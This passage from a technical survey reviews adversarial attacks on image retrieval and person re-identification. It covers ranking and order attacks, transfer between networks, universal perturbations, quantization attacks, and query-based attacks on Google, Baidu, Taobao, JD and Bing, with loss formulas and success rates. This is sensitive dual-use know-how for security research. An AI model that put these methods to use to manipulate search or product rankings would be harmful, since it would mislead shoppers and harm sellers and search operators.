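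Li and colleagues treat the reverse of the clean ranking as the ideal ordering and adjust the perturbation to bring the results closer to it. Like rank, NDCG changes in jumps, so they approximate its gradient by weighting pairs of images according to how much NDCG would change if they swapped places. They keep the calculation manageable by sampling images from clusters of similar embeddings. The attacker needs a representative image collection but no human labels. As with mis-ranking, the attack succeeds when irrelevant results replace relevant ones, especially at the top of the list.

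The list-wise loss was compared with a pairwise loss, which pulls the altered image towards the farthest cluster and pushes it away from its own. On the network used to compute the perturbation, the list-wise loss produced a higher mean drop rate for all six retrieval systems, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points. For ResNet101 with one pooling method, the rate was 68.5% with the list-wise loss and 66.7% with the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss alone therefore achieved most of the damage. The published transfer results cover only the list-wise perturbations, so we can't tell from them whether the additional ranking information helps or hurts on another network.

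Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, go further and specify the order of k chosen candidates. If the attacker wants them to appear as c₁, c₂, …, c_k, the loss is

L(order) = Σ [ d(q + r, cᵢ) − d(q + r, cⱼ) ]₊, summed over all pairs with i < j.

Ordering five candidates takes 10 pairwise inequalities, and ordering 25 takes 300. A semantics-preserving term keeps the candidates near the top of the ranking, because their order doesn't matter if nobody sees them. The attacker has to know which candidates the clean query returns. After a successful attack, the shopper sees the same products in a different order, perhaps with a rival's product moved from second place to fifth. This would be hard to notice, but it could affect sales.

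They score the result with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the desired order minus the share in the wrong order. A random order gives 0 on average and a perfect one gives 1. In white-box attacks on Stanford Online Products with a budget of 4/255, they picked the top five results and specified a random order. Without the semantics-preserving term, τ reached 0.932, or about 97% of pairs in the desired order, but the five products fell from an average position of 2 (counting from zero) to about 974. With the term, their average position was 4.9 and τ was 0.448, or 72% of pairs. For 25 candidates, τ was 0.169, or 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

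Part of the difficulty is geometric. If three candidates lie on a straight line, the middle one can never be the farthest from the query, so some orders are impossible. Embeddings of length one lie on a sphere, where no three points share a straight line, but a similar limit applies. For three evenly spaced points on a short arc, the middle one comes last only if the query is more than 90 degrees away from it. Many other images would probably be closer to such a query than the candidates are. This may help explain why the unrestricted attack got the order nearly right with the candidates ranked around 974th.

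When Zhou and colleagues lacked a system's weights, they repeatedly submitted altered queries and used the returned rankings to estimate which changes helped, rather than relying on transfer. On JD SnapShop, a commercial product search that shows 50 results, they allowed 100 queries per attack and a perturbation budget of 1/255. Average τ was 0.187 for ten candidates and 0.039 for 25, so even with feedback from the attacked system, the attack ordered 25 candidates barely better than chance.

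### Shift distance and shift direction

According to Zhou and colleagues (2020), a ranking attack must move the embedding far enough (the shift distance) and in the right direction (the shift direction). Raising and lowering a candidate often require opposite directions, but both require moving the embedding far enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to resist displacement, as a general defence against all their attacks.

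The distinction suggests which objectives should transfer to another model. Suppose a perturbation computed on a surrogate still moves the embedding by 0.5 in an attacked model with 512-number embeddings, but in an unrelated direction. A random direction in 512 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one, so typically only about 1/√512, or 4%, of the movement lies along the line to a chosen target. The image gets only about 0.02 closer to the target or farther from it, so impersonation, targeted mismatch and promotion would all fail.

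The same movement could still demote a gallery image or dodge a face match. If the image starts at distance 0.4 from a matching query, a perpendicular move of 0.5 increases the distance to about √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64, which may put it behind other gallery images or beyond the match threshold. The hypothesis is therefore that attacks that only displace an embedding transfer best, attacks that must reach a chosen image or query transfer less well, and attacks that must produce an exact order transfer worst. Query attacks are a partial exception. A shift that increases all distances equally leaves the ranking intact, so these attacks need some direction even when the attacker doesn't care which results appear.

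There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Two networks trained to tell people apart may respond to similar cues, such as the colour of a coat, and a perturbation that imitates another person's coat could then move both embeddings in corresponding directions. Pulling an embedding towards a real identity might transfer better than pushing it into a region with no identities, where distances in the surrogate's space may not correspond to distances in another network's. In Zhou and colleagues' small transfer test on handwritten digits, raised candidates kept a larger share of their white-box movement than lowered ones, which also fits the hypothesis poorly.

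A fair comparison of the two kinds of objective would change only the loss and keep the surrogate, images, perturbation budget and number of steps the same. It would also measure how far and in what direction the embedding moves in the attacked model, because a change in rank alone can't separate the effect of distance from that of direction.

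## Whether perturbations made with classification losses disturb similarity search

Many well-known attacks raise a classifier's error instead of changing distances. Whether they also disturb search depends on how the attacker uses the classifier. Papers often merge three different experiments:

- The attacker alters an image to fool an ordinary object classifier, then submits the same image to a search system.
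- The attacker ignores a classifier's class scores and uses the activations inside it as a surrogate embedding.
- The attacker takes a network trained to tell people or items apart and attacks its class scores.

### Images that fool an object classifier

Few studies appear to have directly measured whether an image that fools an object classifier also misleads a search system. Two early papers come close to doing so. Zheng and colleagues compare class attacks with displacement attacks, but they compute both on the re-identification network, and their one test on a different network uses only displacement. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, also compute their perturbations from a retrieval network's own features. They argue that an attacker can use class boundaries to decide which way to push an image, but has no such guide when attacking a retrieval system.

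Their control with random noise suggests that a perturbation's direction matters a great deal. On photographs of Oxford landmarks, their attack lowered mAP from 74.4 to 2.3, while noise that degraded the queries about as much lowered it only to 71.5. A perturbation computed on a classifier would therefore need to have something in common with the ones that damage retrieval.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, give a reason to expect weak transfer. They argue that a classifier's final layers react strongly to small changes around an object's key points, whereas a retrieval embedding pools activations over the whole image and should be less sensitive to local changes. This contrast fits AlexNet and VGG16 better than ResNets, which also pool their activations before computing class scores. Pooling also doesn't protect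 an embedding from a perturbation computed on that same embedding. In Zhao and colleagues' white-box test, with a large budget of 0.1, the mAP of a VGG16 system on the Oxford photographs fell from 84.9 to 9.3.

Image size is a more practical obstacle, because classifiers usually take images of one fixed size while search systems accept many. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* reports that perturbations trained only on 362 by 362 pixel images reduced the retrieval scores of an AlexNet system by 17% and those of a VGG-16 system by 26%. Varying the size during training increased the reductions to 57% and 64%. These were white-box attacks on the retrieval networks, so a perturbation from a fixed-size classifier could lose much of its effect because of image size rather than its classification loss.

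The closest recent evidence comes from Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They froze DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, and trained two small networks (heads) on its features, one for classification and one for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The perturbations changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 2.5 brightness steps. Perturbations computed against the classification head had only a limited effect on segmentation, although both heads received features from the same network. Perturbations that displaced the shared features disrupted both tasks.

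An attack could harm a search system more than it harmed the segmentation head, because retrieval normally uses a single vector for the whole image, as classification does, while segmentation needs features for each part of the image. The experiment still shows that an attack can defeat one use of a network's features and leave another largely intact.

### A classifier's features as the surrogate embedding

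An attacker who has only a classifier can still target the distances between images by measuring them in the classifier's internal activations. This attack doesn't use class labels, although the classifier learned its features from them. Li and colleagues did this with ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture as the systems they attacked, and lowered an AlexNet system's scores by about a third and a VGG-16 system's by slightly less.

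Those classifiers were better surrogates than retrieval networks with other architectures. The best perturbation from a VGG-16 or ResNet101 retrieval network lowered the same AlexNet system's scores by only 16%, and the best from a retrieval network with another architecture lowered the VGG-16 system's scores by 22%. Sharing an architecture and starting weights with the attacked model helped more than sharing its task. The classifiers' features were still far from perfect substitutes, since perturbations computed on the attacked systems themselves lowered scores by 57% and 64%.

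Newer attacks apply the same idea to large general-purpose networks that many applications share. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports that attacking the internal structure of vision transformers and of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, disrupts retrieval between images and text as well as classification, captioning and segmentation. Pulfer and colleagues likewise conclude that feature attacks generalize across tasks. These results support the view that attacks transfer by displacing shared features, but they don't show that fooling a classifier is enough to disrupt a search.

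### Class scores of a network trained for search

An attacker who holds a re-identification network with its classifying layer still attached can attack the class scores directly. In Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-50, the scores are a linear function of the embedding f:

p = Wf + b.

The classifier's weights W and bias b are fixed after training, so an attack can change the class scores only by changing the embedding. This is why perturbations made with a classification loss can disrupt a search for someone absent from the training set.

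The class attack's weakness is the direction in which it pushes the embedding. Each row of W belongs to one training person. A class attack pushes the embedding away from the row of the highest-scoring person or towards the row of the lowest-scoring one, and neither row need be closely related to where a new person's images lie. The embedding has 2,048 numbers, while the Market-1501 training set has only 751 people, so the embedding could move in at least 1,297 independent directions without changing any class score. The gradient of a class loss has no component in those directions.

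Zheng and colleagues tried three class attacks on Market-1501 queries. One takes a single large gradient step away from the highest-scoring class, another takes many small steps away from it, and the third takes many small steps towards the lowest-scoring class. Recall@1 was 88.6% on clean queries. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the three class attacks and the displacement attack had almost the same effect, reducing recall@1 to between 81% and 84%. At 8/255, the class attacks reduced it to between 28% and 39%, and the displacement attack reduced it to 11%. At 16/255, the class attacks reduced it to between 5% and 11%, and the displacement attack reduced it to 0.7%.

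The attacks ranked differently on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the test images belong to the training classes. At 4/255, the attack that takes many small steps away from the top class left the classifier with 5.0% accuracy, while displacement left it with 27.6%. On Market-1501 at the same budget, displacement reduced recall@1 to 53.6%, and the classification attack reduced it to 61.2%. At small budgets, each objective worked better on the task it was designed for.

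The advantage of displacement also depends on details other than the loss. On a stronger part-based re-identification network with a clean recall@1 of 92.7%, displacement at 16/255 reduced recall@1 to 34.0%. The two class attacks that take many small steps reduced it only to 73.0% and 72.5%, but the single-step class attack, which uses the same loss as one of them, reduced it to 37.1%. The single-step attack may have done better partly because it changes almost every pixel value by the full budget.

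Li and colleagues ran a similar white-box comparison on landmark photographs. They grouped images by the attacked network's own embeddings, trained a classifier to predict the groups, and computed a universal perturbation to fool it. The table compares the mean drop rate of this perturbation with that of one computed with their pairwise loss. Generalized-mean pooling is a trainable compromise between average and maximum pooling.

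| Retrieval system | Class loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, maximum pooling | 15.5% | 44.4% |
| AlexNet, generalized-mean pooling | 43.5% | 54.1% |
| VGG-16, maximum pooling | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| VGG-16, generalized-mean pooling | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| ResNet101, maximum pooling | 31.3% | 59.7% |
| ResNet101, generalized-mean pooling | 23.8% | 66.7% |

The class loss did worse on all six systems, by margins ranging from about 5 points for VGG-16 to 43 points for ResNet101. Part of the gap may come from the particular class loss used. It drops to zero as soon as any other group outscores the original one, so the attack gains nothing by moving an image farther. The pairwise loss stays above zero until the farthest group is closer than the image's own group by a set margin. A class loss that did not drop to zero so early might do better.

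*Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* includes an ablation in which the researchers swapped one component of the attack and kept the rest. They attacked AlignedReID, a part-based network, in the white-box setting on Market-1501 with a budget of 16/255. Rank-1 accuracy without the attack was 91.8%.

| Loss | Rank-1 accuracy left | mAP left |
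|---|---|---|
| Conventional misclassification loss | 28.5% | 23.8 |
| Modified misclassification loss | 13.7% | 12.5 |
| Mis-ranking loss | 4.5% | 5.1 |
| Modified misclassification and mis-ranking losses together | 1.4% | 2.3 |

The modified loss puts part of its weight on the least likely person and spreads the rest evenly over everyone except the correct one. Mis-ranking clearly did better than either class loss, but adding a class loss to it improved the attack further, which suggests that class losses are of some use against rankings.

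The 28.5% probably understates what a conventional class loss can do. The Mis-Ranking paper attributes the poor result to a conflict between that loss and the visual-quality loss. It also tests two attacks from classification research on the same network. GAP, which trains a generator, left rank-1 accuracy at 10.1%, and projected gradient descent left it at 10.2%. Across the ten re-identification networks tested on Market-1501, rank-1 accuracy fell to between 2.3% and 10.1% under GAP and to between 0.9% and 5.0% under the full mis-ranking attack. If GAP and projected gradient descent kept their usual objectives, class attacks can ruin a ranking almost completely when the attacker has the network's weights.

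### Classifier attacks retrained on pedestrians

White-box results don't show whether these perturbations transfer. Bian and colleagues retrained four generator attacks from classification research (GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA) on a single re-identification surrogate. They also retrained PDCL-Attack, which guides the perturbation with a vision-language model (one trained on both images and text). The surrogate was IDE, a plain ResNet-50 trained on DukeMTMC, and the budget was 8/255.

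The table gives the share of mAP that each attack removed. The cross-dataset column covers one attacked model, a second IDE network trained on Market-1501, which has a clean mAP of 75.5. The other columns give the mDR over eight models with other architectures.

| Attack | Cross-dataset, IDE only | Cross-model | Cross-model and test | Cross-model and dataset | Cross-model, dataset and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
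| GAP | 86.2% | 63.3% | 38.7% | 32.7% | 24.1% |
| CDA | 82.4% | 67.6% | 37.0% | 30.0% | 23.1% |
| LTP | 87.9% | 53.0% | 36.2% | 25.3% | 21.5% |
| BIA | 80.4% | 32.9% | 24.5% | 21.9% | 16.2% |
| PDCL-Attack | 90.2% | 70.8% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 36.2% |
| Mis-Ranking | 64.4% | 73.1% | 37.0% | 43.8% | 35.5% |

In the cross-model and dataset setting, GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA reduced mAP by 22% to 33%, well below the 43.8% for Mis-Ranking. Bian and colleagues suggest this is probably because classification losses are poorly suited to retrieval.

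### Whether the loss explains the gap

Perturbations made with classification losses can severely disrupt re-identification networks. When only the architecture changed, GAP removed 63.3% of mAP and CDA 67.6%, not far behind Mis-Ranking's 73.1%. When the architecture stayed the same but the training data and queries changed, all four classification-loss attacks removed at least 80%, while Mis-Ranking removed only 64%. In both cases, the people being searched for were not training classes, so when these attacks fail, the open label set can't be the reason.

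The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate classification losses from ranking losses. Bian and colleagues describe BIA's approach as disrupting low-level features, so we may learn little about classification losses from its weak results. Mis-Ranking also includes a misclassification loss, and its discriminator, the network its generator trains against, is unusually elaborate. In the Mis-Ranking paper's white-box test at 10/255, replacing that discriminator with a common one raised rank-1 accuracy after the attack from 24.4% to 53.3%. The discriminator could therefore account for a good part of the difference between Mis-Ranking and GAP.

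The results for individual models point to architecture instead. In the cross-model and dataset setting, GAP lowered the mAP of BOT, a ResNet like the surrogate, from 85.4 to 46.1, and Mis-Ranking lowered it to 46.3. On LSRO, which uses the DenseNet architecture, GAP lowered mAP from 77.2 to 53.9, while Mis-Ranking lowered it to 36.7. The cross-model setting shows the same pattern. GAP did slightly better than Mis-Ranking on BOT (an mAP of 12.9 against 14.4) and worse on LSRO (14.6 against 6.8).

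One possible explanation is that a generator can change class scores by exploiting features that its surrogate shares mainly with networks of similar design. Starting from the same ImageNet weights could add to the effect. Neither factor would help the attack much against a DenseNet trained on other pedestrians.

The closest test of the loss alone compares GAP with Bian and colleagues' baseline, a generator trained on the same surrogate and dataset to displace the embedding. The baseline removed 40.2% of mAP in the cross-model and dataset setting, 7.5 points more than GAP, although the two attacks may differ in other ways. Its advantage varied by target model. It reduced LSRO's mAP to 38.3, compared with 53.9 for GAP, but GAP was slightly stronger against BOT, reducing mAP to 46.1 compared with the baseline's 46.9. On TransReID, a vision transformer, mAP fell from 86.6 to 68.4 under the baseline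 and 66.5 under GAP. These results suggest that an attacker who expects a ResNet loses little by using a classifier attack such as GAP, but that displacing the embedding works better against some other convolutional networks.

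## Altered queries against unseen image retrieval networks

An attacker may alter a query to make the search return any wrong results (an untargeted attack) or the results of one particular image (a targeted attack). An untargeted attack only has to move the query away from its correct matches in the embedding space, while a targeted attack has to move it close to the chosen image. A large fall in mAP means that an untargeted attack succeeded but that a targeted attack failed, because a targeted attack should keep mAP at the level the chosen image would have produced.

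### Wrong results in landmark searches

*Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* adds one fixed perturbation to every query and tests every pairing of six landmark search systems, which combine three architectures with two pooling methods. The table shows the share of the clean retrieval scores that the perturbation removed, averaged over the pooling methods. When the surrogate and the attacked system have the same architecture, the average includes only pairs with different pooling methods.

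| Surrogate | AlexNet attacked | VGG-16 attacked | ResNet101 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| VGG-16 | 15% | 63% | 19% |
| ResNet101 | 15% | 22% | 63% |

In every pairing of different architectures, the attack lowered scores by less than a quarter. This may be because perturbations computed on systems with the same architecture look alike even when the pooling differs, while those from different architectures look clearly different.

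Zhao and colleagues got much stronger transfer with UAA-GAN, a generator that makes a separate perturbation for each query and pushes its embedding away from the original. They tested it on photographs of Paris with a large perturbation budget of 0.1. Perturbations made on a VGG16 system with maximum pooling lowered the mAP of a ResNet101 system with generalized-mean pooling from 90.7 to 32.4. Perturbations made on the ResNet101 system lowered it to 26.2, so the attack was only slightly weaker when made on a different system.

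Perturbations transferred less well from ResNet101 to VGG16 than from VGG16 to ResNet101. Averaged over three pooling methods, VGG16 perturbations removed 54% of the ResNet101 systems' mAP, and ResNet101 perturbations removed 42% of the VGG16 systems' mAP. When only the pooling changed, perturbations removed 63% of mAP for ResNet101 and 74% for VGG16.

Gaussian noise of the same strength lowered the ResNet101 system with generalized-mean pooling from 90.7 to 86.5 and changed the other five systems by less than a point, so noise doesn't explain these results. UAA-GAN's advantage over the universal perturbation could come from its large perturbation budget or from fitting each perturbation to its query, but the two papers differ in too many ways to tell which matters more.

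In both papers, only the network's architecture was new to the attacker. The retrieval networks were all trained on photographs from one landmark collection, and the attackers took their training images from the same collection. Zhao and colleagues also trained generators on 2,000 general ImageNet photographs, and in most cases these did nearly as much white-box damage as the generators trained on landmarks. An attacker may therefore not need landmark photographs, but Zhao and colleagues report cross-network results only for the generators trained on landmarks.

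The universal perturbation paper also includes a test on Google Images, where the network, its training data and the gallery were all unknown. For 100 landmark photographs, 62.85% of the images Google returned for the clean query were missing from the results for the altered one. This percentage is hard to interpret because it includes missing images that were replaced by other photographs of the same building, and because the paper gives no comparable figure for random noise.

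### Compressed embeddings

Large search engines often compress their embeddings to save memory and time. *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) attacks one common method, product quantization, which cuts an embedding into equal pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a small codebook. For each piece, the system stores only the entry's index, which takes up 8 bits if the codebook has 256 entries.

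This replacement gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a slight movement of the embedding usually leaves the nearest entry unchanged. Feng and colleagues therefore swap the hard choice for probabilities. If z is one piece of the embedding and c₁, c₂, … are the codebook entries, entry k gets the probability

p(k) = exp(z·cₖ) / Σ exp(z·cⱼ), summed over all entries j.

The attacker computes these probabilities for the clean query (p) and the altered one (p̂), and solves

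maximize −Σ p(k) log p̂(k),

summing over all entries and all pieces. The altered query then moves away from every entry that the clean query was close to. An attack on the nearest entry alone may only move the piece to a similar entry next door, but it did nearly as much damage in white-box tests. On a 16-bit AlexNet system, it cut mAP on CIFAR-10 from 81.0 to 13.7, compared with 12.3 for the attack on all entries.

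Compression by itself gives little protection. Feng and colleagues computed altered queries on a 16-bit AlexNet system and submitted them to a 36-bit system built on the same network. The 36-bit system's mAP fell from 84.1 to 17.0, about the same as with queries computed on that system itself (17.2). They attribute the transfer to the codebooks, which all consist of cluster centres from the same embedding space.

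Changing the network made a much larger difference. The next table shows mAP on CIFAR-10 after an attack with a budget of 8/255, for systems that compress both queries and gallery.

| Attacked network | No attack | Altered on ResNet-18 | Altered on ResNet-34 | Altered on ResNet-50 | Altered on VGG11 | Altered on VGG13 | Altered on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.7 | 9.5 | 30.8 | 38.6 | 71.0 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
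| ResNet-34 | 89.2 | 36.8 | 10.8 | 32.7 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.1 | 46.0 | 33.8 | 10.5 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| VGG11 | 84.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 12.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| VGG13 | 85.0 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 12.2 | 49.8 |
| VGG16 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 49.7 | 13.6 |

Queries altered using ResNet-18 cut mAP from 89.2 to 36.8 on ResNet-34, but only from 84.3 to 66.9 on VGG11. The white-box scores, between 9.5 and 13.6, are about what a random ranking would get, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

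Feng and colleagues report average drops of 68.5% within the ResNet family, 51.6% within the VGG family and 24.9% between families. The within-family averages are inflated because they include white-box results. Without those results, the drops are 58.6% for ResNets and 35.0% for VGGs, which are still larger than the drop between families, though only modestly for VGGs.

### Why related networks share weaknesses

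ResNets of different depths repeat the same kind of block, in which a shortcut adds the input of a few layers to their output. VGG networks stack plain layers without shortcuts. Two networks with the same building blocks and training images probably come to rely on similar faint patterns, so a change that disturbs one also disturbs the other. The similar-looking universal perturbations fit this explanation, though neither paper tests it directly.

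Transfer also depends on the surrogate itself, not only on whether it shares a family with the target. Queries altered using VGG11 removed only 23% of the mAP of VGG16, a member of the same family, while queries altered using VGG16 removed 34% of the mAP of ResNet-34. VGG16 was a better surrogate than VGG11 against every other network in the table.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is also easy in one respect, because its test images belong to the ten classes the networks learned. The landmark experiments show a similar drop between architectures in a more realistic search task.

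### The results of a chosen image

The targeted mismatch attack of Tolias and colleagues disguises a hidden query as an innocuous picture, such as a flower. The attacker can match the hidden query's final embedding (the descriptor loss), its whole grids of activations before pooling (the tensor loss), or only the histogram of activations in each channel (the histogram loss).

Suppose one channel has four cells, with activations 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2 for the hidden query and 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.8 for the altered picture. The tensor loss is above zero because the values sit in different cells. The histogram loss is zero because the values themselves are the same. The difference after pooling is also zero, since both sets of activations have a maximum of 0.8 and an average of 0.25.

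Both losses worked almost perfectly when the attacker knew the network but not the pooling method. On AlexNet with the Paris photographs, mAP fell by at most 0.8 points with the histogram loss and 0.7 with the tensor loss across five pooling methods. Averaging the descriptor loss over three likely pooling methods did slightly better, with a drop of at most 0.5 points, even though the average left out two of the five methods.

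An unknown image size caused more trouble, because the perturbation consists largely of fine detail that shrinking can destroy or distort. Even two programs that use the same shrinking method can produce different embeddings from such an image. Tolias and colleagues dealt with this in two steps during optimization:

- They shrank the altered picture and the hidden query to several sizes and averaged the loss over them, so that the attack did not depend on one size.
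- They blurred the images slightly before shrinking them, which stopped the optimizer from relying on the finest detail.

The blur gets wider as the final size gets smaller. When an image shrinks from 1,024 to 512 pixels, the blur has a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels. On ResNet18 at 512 pixels, blurring reduced the loss of mAP from 17.1 to 4.9 points on Holidays, a collection of holiday photographs, and from 20.6 to 11.3 points on Copydays. But on the Oxford photographs at 768 pixels, blurring increased the loss from 3.7 to 5.3 points.

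Tolias and colleagues optimized the images on AlexNet and ResNet18 together, averaging the two losses, but the attack failed when they tested the images on VGG16, an unseen network.

| Collection | Hidden query on VGG16 | Altered picture on VGG16 | Change on AlexNet | Change on ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 38.1 | 3.2 | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| Paris | 54.0 | 6.6 | −5.5 | −0.8 |
| Holidays | 85.7 | 13.1 | −3.1 | +1.0 |
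| Copydays | 80.0 | 7.1 | −4.9 | −0.8 |

The 72.6-point fall on Holidays means that the altered flower did not return the hidden query's results. The same fall would be a success for an attacker who wanted wrong results. It doesn't show that the perturbation disturbed VGG16, because an ordinary flower would presumably have scored badly too, and VGG16 may just have responded to the flower.

Tolias and colleagues set the penalty on visible change to zero in this test, so the need to keep the perturbation faint can't explain the failure. Adding a strong penalty made the match worse even on AlexNet, where the average cosine similarity to the hidden query fell from 0.990 to 0.767.

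The researchers concluded that this kind of transfer is harder than transfer between classifiers, but they based the comparison on earlier classification research and did not run the two attacks side by side. A plausible reason for the difference is that a targeted attack on a classifier succeeds anywhere inside the chosen class's region, while this attack has to land close enough to one image to share its nearest neighbours. The evidence against transfer is strong for VGG16, but it comes from one attacked network and two old surrogates.

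### Steering commercial searches towards a category

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to that conclusion. Its attack, UnivIntruder, uses CLIP as its only surrogate. CLIP's image and text encoders place a picture close to a matching description in a shared embedding space. The attacker names a target in words, such as "hen", and computes one perturbation T to add to any picture.

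In each round, the attacker takes a picture x with a known label and measures two directions:

image direction = E(x + T) − E(x)

text direction = E("hen") − E(label of x)

E is the image or text encoder, depending on the input. The attacker adjusts T so that the image direction lines up with the text direction for "hen" and not with those for other labels. Subtracting the clean picture removes quirks of the training photographs, such as a blue tint, that T might otherwise correct. The attacker also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the pictures so that T can't depend on small details of how CLIP responds. These random changes mattered most. Without them, at a budget of 32/255, the success rate against ImageNet classifiers fell by 57 to 75 percentage points.

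Xu and colleagues altered 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and "hen" as the target, then submitted them by hand to four commercial image search services. For each service, the table compares UnivIntruder with the best of four earlier targeted attacks.

| Service | UnivIntruder | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 12% |
| Baidu | 84% | 23% |
| Taobao | 68% | 16% |
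| JD | 79% | 21% |

In one example, Google returned a Wyandotte, a breed of chicken, for a photograph of a squirrel monkey behind wire mesh, and Baidu returned a junglefowl.

The definition of success is generous because it includes other birds and objects that merely resemble a hen, such as a plate with a hen pattern. More than 40% of the results on every service fell into the target category itself, which is still impressive. About 6% of ImageNet's classes are birds, so a few photographs may have counted as successes without any perturbation, unless Xu and colleagues left birds out of the sample.

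The choice of target may also inflate the attack's measured success. In tests on ImageNet classifiers at 32/255, the average success rate was 69.7% for "hen" but only 23.0% for "Labrador retriever". Xu and colleagues suggest that Baidu's network may resemble CLIP. If so, its 84% could partly be another family effect.

UnivIntruder shows that a perturbation can push unseen search engines toward a chosen category, which the collapse on VGG16 gave little reason to expect. It doesn't overturn the finding about chosen images, because any picture of a hen counts as a success. Someone who wants to find copies of one private photograph needs that photograph's neighbours, and other pictures from the same broad category are useless.

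A comparison in the same paper suggests that the stricter goal remains difficult. Xu and colleagues tested AdvEmbed, an attack that matches the embedding of a chosen input. It worked on two systems whose embedding model was consistent with the attacker's but failed on black-box services, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E 3. These were illustrative cases of captioning and image generation, so they are only indirect evidence about search.

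A deep hashing system reduces each image to a short binary code and ranks the gallery by how many bits differ from the query's code. Feng and colleagues cite HAG, a 2018 attack on such systems. A targeted attack has to reproduce most of the chosen image's code, but each value only needs to fall on the correct side of a threshold, which makes the attack easier on a network the attacker has a copy of. On another network, the same bit may represent something else, so the attack again depends on both networks responding to the same patterns.

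### Transfer compared with repeated queries

Attackers who can submit images to a search engine can use its results in addition to a surrogate model. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on engines that return a ranked list without similarity scores. The attack aims only for wrong results, and it succeeds if none of the original top results remain among the new ones.

QAIR measures progress from a list by giving each place a weight that falls steeply with rank. For each original result still in the list, it multiplies the weights of the result's old and new places, then adds these products to get the loss. With three places, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so an unchanged list has a loss of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If the first result drops to second place and the others disappear, the loss is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and it reaches zero once all three are gone.

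QAIR also uses queries to build a surrogate. The attacker submits an arbitrary image, then submits ten of the results, and repeats this twice more for each new query, for a total of 1,111 queries. Each ranked list shows which of two images the engine ranks closer to the query, so the attacker can train a surrogate on these comparisons with a triplet loss. The attacker then uses the surrogate to find candidate directions for the perturbation and tests them with further queries.

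Li and colleagues compared QAIR with three transfer attacks on 100 photographs from the bird species dataset CUB-200, with a budget of 0.05. FGSM takes one gradient step, BIM takes many, and MIM takes many while carrying over part of each earlier step.

| Attack | Recall@1 | Recall@8 | Recall@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| FGSM (transfer) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| BIM (transfer) | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
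| MIM (transfer) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| QAIR (queries) | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

QAIR beat the best transfer attack by four photographs at Recall@1 and was no better at Recall@32, so a good transfer attack was nearly as effective here for an attacker who wants wrong results. QAIR used an average of 93 queries per photograph, on top of those needed to build the surrogate.

QAIR's success depends heavily on transfer. In a version with a simpler loss, random directions left Recall@1 at 0.59, almost the clean score. Directions from an ordinary ImageNet network lowered it to 0.36, and directions from the surrogate built with queries lowered it to 0.31. With the full loss, Recall@1 still varied with the surrogate's architecture, from 0.14 for DenseNet121 to 0.28 for VGG16.

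The universal perturbation paper also found that a surrogate network works better when it is trained to reproduce the attacked system's rankings. A perturbation computed on such a network lowered an AlexNet system's scores by 40% and a VGG-16 system's by 45%, compared with 33% and 29% for ImageNet surrogates. However, the attacker had to know the system's architecture, which the operator of a commercial engine is unlikely to disclose.

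Li and colleagues tested QAIR on Bing Visual Search with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 0.1 and an ordinary ImageNet ResNet50 as the surrogate. The attack replaced all of the first 100 results for 98% of the photographs, using an average of 33 queries. In some of these cases the new results were still relevant, because Bing's gallery can hold thousands of pictures similar to a query. The share of searches that returned irrelevant results may therefore be lower than 98%. Li and colleagues also warn that Bing's frequent updates can make an altered image ineffective within a few days.

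## Altered gallery images that rise or sink in other people's searches

An attacker who alters a query affects one search, but a seller adds an altered product photograph to the gallery once and cannot control the searches that follow. The photograph has to outrank unaltered ones for queries the seller has never seen, from customers who may describe or photograph the product in many ways.

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) notes that shops can rarely photograph a whole catalogue themselves, so they commonly let suppliers provide the images. Some shops also use features of those images to decide which products to recommend, so a supplier can raise a product's predicted relevance by altering its photograph. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines image perturbations with user interactions. Recommenders usually also use each customer's past purchases or clicks, so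 attacks on them are only a rough guide to attacks on image search.

### One image against many queries

On Stanford Online Products, Zhou and colleagues picked candidate images at random and tried to move each one up the search results for one to ten random queries. They had the network's weights and knew the queries. The table gives the candidates' average normalized rank.

| Budget ε | One query | Two queries | Five queries | Ten queries |
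|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
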